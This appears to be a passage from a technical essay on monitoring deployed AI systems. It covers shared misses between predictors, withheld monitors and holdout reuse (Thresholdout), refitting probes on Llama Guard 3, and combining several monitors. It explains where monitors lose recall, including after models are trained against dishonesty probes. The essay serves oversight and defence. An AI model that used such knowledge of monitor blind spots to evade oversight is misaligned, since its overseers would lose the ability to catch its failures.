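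Random release is unacceptable when one failure could cause serious or irreversible harm. If the medicine assistant's operator released 2% of flagged answers, about 18 dangerous doses per million queries would reach users. The same objection applies to instructions for making weapons, or to an agent about to delete a company's only copy of its records. A silent trial is also unacceptable in these cases if it replaces a working safeguard. Developers can instead run the new monitor silently while the old one keeps blocking, but they need private review, a simulator or a copy of the agent's environment to label the blocked cases.

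### Two predictors trained on the same labels

Failure labels are scarce, so developers may want to use all of them for both jobs. They could train an assessor on the text of each question to guide the search, and a probe on the model's activations to monitor live answers. They would have to build and maintain two predictors, but without collecting twice as many failures.

The best evidence that this reduces shared misses comes from Anthropic's probe and two text classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues trained on examples from the same source. The probe's scores were less correlated with one text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier stopped many more recorded attacks than either did alone, while combining the two text classifiers gave only a modest improvement.

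This evidence is indirect, because all three predictors acted as monitors and none guided a search. The researchers also chose the weights for each combination using the same attacks they tested it on, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they should. A low correlation across all scores also doesn't show how often two predictors miss the same failures.

Developers can measure that overlap directly if they have failures they found without using either predictor. Suppose each predictor misses 10% of failures. In a sample of 100 such failures, both would miss about one if their misses were independent and about ten if they were identical. A sample of that size can distinguish these extremes but can't measure a moderate overlap precisely.

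Some of the labels should come from random tests or user reports, because both predictors may still miss kinds of failure absent from the shared labels.

### A monitor withheld from searching and repair

Developers can also withhold the monitor from anyone who searches for failures or repairs the system. One team uses its own predictor to guide the search, while another trains the monitor and measures its recall on the finished system. The main drawback is that testers can't use a predictor that could have helped them. The monitor's team may also need its own labels, because sharing labels makes the two predictors more alike.

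The argument for this arrangement is mostly theoretical, and the arrangement helps less the more the monitor and the search guide miss the same failures. In the medicine illustration, the undetected failure rate fell from 100 per million to 14.5 per million when their misses were independent, but only to about 69 per million when their misses overlapped.

MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for using a detector only on finished models. The argument assumes that each training method has an independent chance of working. One commenter expects the methods to succeed or fail together, in which case trying another method after the detector rejects a model would help less. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful when kept out of it.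 In its view, the measures kept out determine how well developers can measure alignment after training.

A withheld monitor becomes less independent each time its results influence development. Statisticians know the same problem from withheld test sets. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated it with random data:

1. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 withheld cases, each with 10,000 numerical features. The labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data.
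2. They kept the features that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets.
3. They combined 500 of these into a classifier and measured its accuracy on the withheld cases.

The measured accuracy was over 63%. The withheld cases had already helped to choose the features, so they no longer gave a fair test.

An audit can also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose experts check 30,000 unflagged answers and find three dangerous doses, and developers add a rule to fix each one. If the experts check the same 30,000 questions again, they will find no failures, although the true failure rate may hardly have changed. Using new questions each time avoids this problem, but repeated attempts still raise the chance that a version passes by luck. If ten successive versions all have a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass a fresh audit.

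Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, which makes a withheld set last longer. When an analyst asks for an average, such as a classifier's accuracy, the program compares the average on the training set with that on the withheld set. If the two are close, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the withheld set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the withheld value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

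Similarly, the team that holds the monitor could tell developers only whether recall on the withheld failures is far below recall on their own test failures, and limit how many times it reports a gap. However, Thresholdout itself is too imprecise for very low failure rates. The experiment used a threshold of 0.04, which is 400 times an undetected failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The number of cases the method needs grows with 1/τ², where τ is the allowed error. For τ = 0.0001, that factor alone is 100 million.

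Live alarms can also end the separation. When the withheld monitor flags real failures, developers will want to repair them. The monitor then guides the search for failures and loses recall just as a shared predictor does. The repairs are worth making, but developers would have to measure recall again afterwards. They also need another source of failures, such as random audits, to reduce the number that the monitor misses.

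### Refitting and recalibrating after each repair

Developers can retrain a predictor whenever the system changes, rather than withhold it. They label new cases, refit the predictor on some of them, set the threshold on others and test the result on the rest. For probes, Duan suggests realigning the activations first and collecting labels only if the probe still performs badly. Refitting can also work after developers have trained the model against its probes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new probes for dishonesty reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, although the test examples came from the same source as the training examples.

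Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a full maintenance procedure on a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3. They added small probes that read the classifier's activations and estimate the chance that its verdict is wrong. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and the other handles "unsafe" ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. The system counts how often the probes doubt a verdict. It raises an alarm if the count stays above its usual level.
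2. Developers label new cases from the current traffic and use them to refit and recalibrate the probes.
3. They test the new probes on separate cases. They accept them only if recall and the rate of wrongly blocked cases stay close to their earlier values.
4. If the new probes fail, developers label more cases. If they use up their labelling budget, they fine-tune the classifier itself.

The researchers simulated changes in traffic by adding ten kinds of harmful content left out of the probes' training, and repeated each test ten times. In a separate detection test, the alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new content made up about 11.5% of traffic. The procedure repaired 79 of the 100 cases within the labelling budget, and 87 when only the supply of data limited the labelling. Sandoval and Topcu point out that tracking only how often the classifier blocks traffic would miss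 harmful content that gets through, because that content doesn't change the number of blocks.

These results show that refitting can work when the new failures are common. The repaired medicine assistant gives a dangerous dose in only one of every 6,900 queries, far too rarely to set off such an alarm. The alarm also depends on the probes' own estimates, so it can miss failures that the probes confidently classify as correct verdicts. The experiment changed the traffic rather than repairing the guarded system, and a language model supplied the labels.

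Developers must also repeat the audit each time they refit the monitor. They can add failures found in the audit to the training data, but they then need new cases to test the refitted monitor. If they release a new version every month and want the same guarantee each time, they must check at least 30,000 unflagged cases a month.

### Several monitors of different kinds

Developers can run several monitors and act when any of them raises an alarm. This catches more failures than one monitor would if the monitors miss different failures, but false alarms add up across monitors, as they do when one monitor checks a task repeatedly. The combined false positive rate lies between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates. Acting only when the monitors agree would reduce both false alarms and recall, as in a cascade.

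Adding more monitors may stop improving detection after the first few. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used up to three classifiers to detect changes in traffic. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, the best pair 48, and all three together 48. The paper didn't lower each classifier's false positive rate to compensate for using more of them, so even the small gain from the second may be overstated.

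A study of aircraft landing from April 2026 gives a more detailed test. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a neural network to find the runway in a camera image and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images. It made an error on 20.2% of them. The researchers added three monitors:

- A flight monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits for a normal landing.
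- An image monitor checks whether brightness, colour saturation and two other properties are within the range of the training images.
- An activation monitor compares the network's activations with those recorded when it found the runway correctly.

The table gives the safety gain and availability cost as percentages of all images, followed by the share of rejected images that the network got wrong.

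| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Activation | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

The separate gains add up to 12.7%, and the combination achieved about three quarters of that. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other. Together they caught 48% of the errors, slightly less than the 51% expected if their misses were independent. They also needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images, and the researchers consider the availability of such systems still too low for safety-critical use.

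The near-additive gains are weaker evidence than they seem. Together, the three monitors rejected about 41% of images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The flight and image monitors did little better than random rejection on these images, and monitors that reject at random also miss errors independently of each other. Only the activation monitor was clearly better than random.

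The image monitor was more useful on deliberately degraded images. With the heaviest random noise, the network made errors on 81.6% of images. The image monitor rejected every image, while the activation monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. With moderate frosted-glass blur, however, the image monitor caught just 16% of the errors, about the same as the activation monitor. Which monitor is worth adding therefore depends on the conditions developers expect.

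Developers who already have a search guide and a separate monitor could also run the guide live. In the medicine illustration, if the two predictors' misses were independent, this would lower the undetected failure rate only from 14.5 to 10 per million, because repairs have already removed most of the failures the guide would flag. With a false positive rate of 1%, the guide would also add nearly 10,000 false alarms per million queries. Running a third predictor of a different kind instead, with the same recall and false positive rate and independent misses, would lower the undetected failure rate to about 1.5 per million while adding the same number of false alarms.
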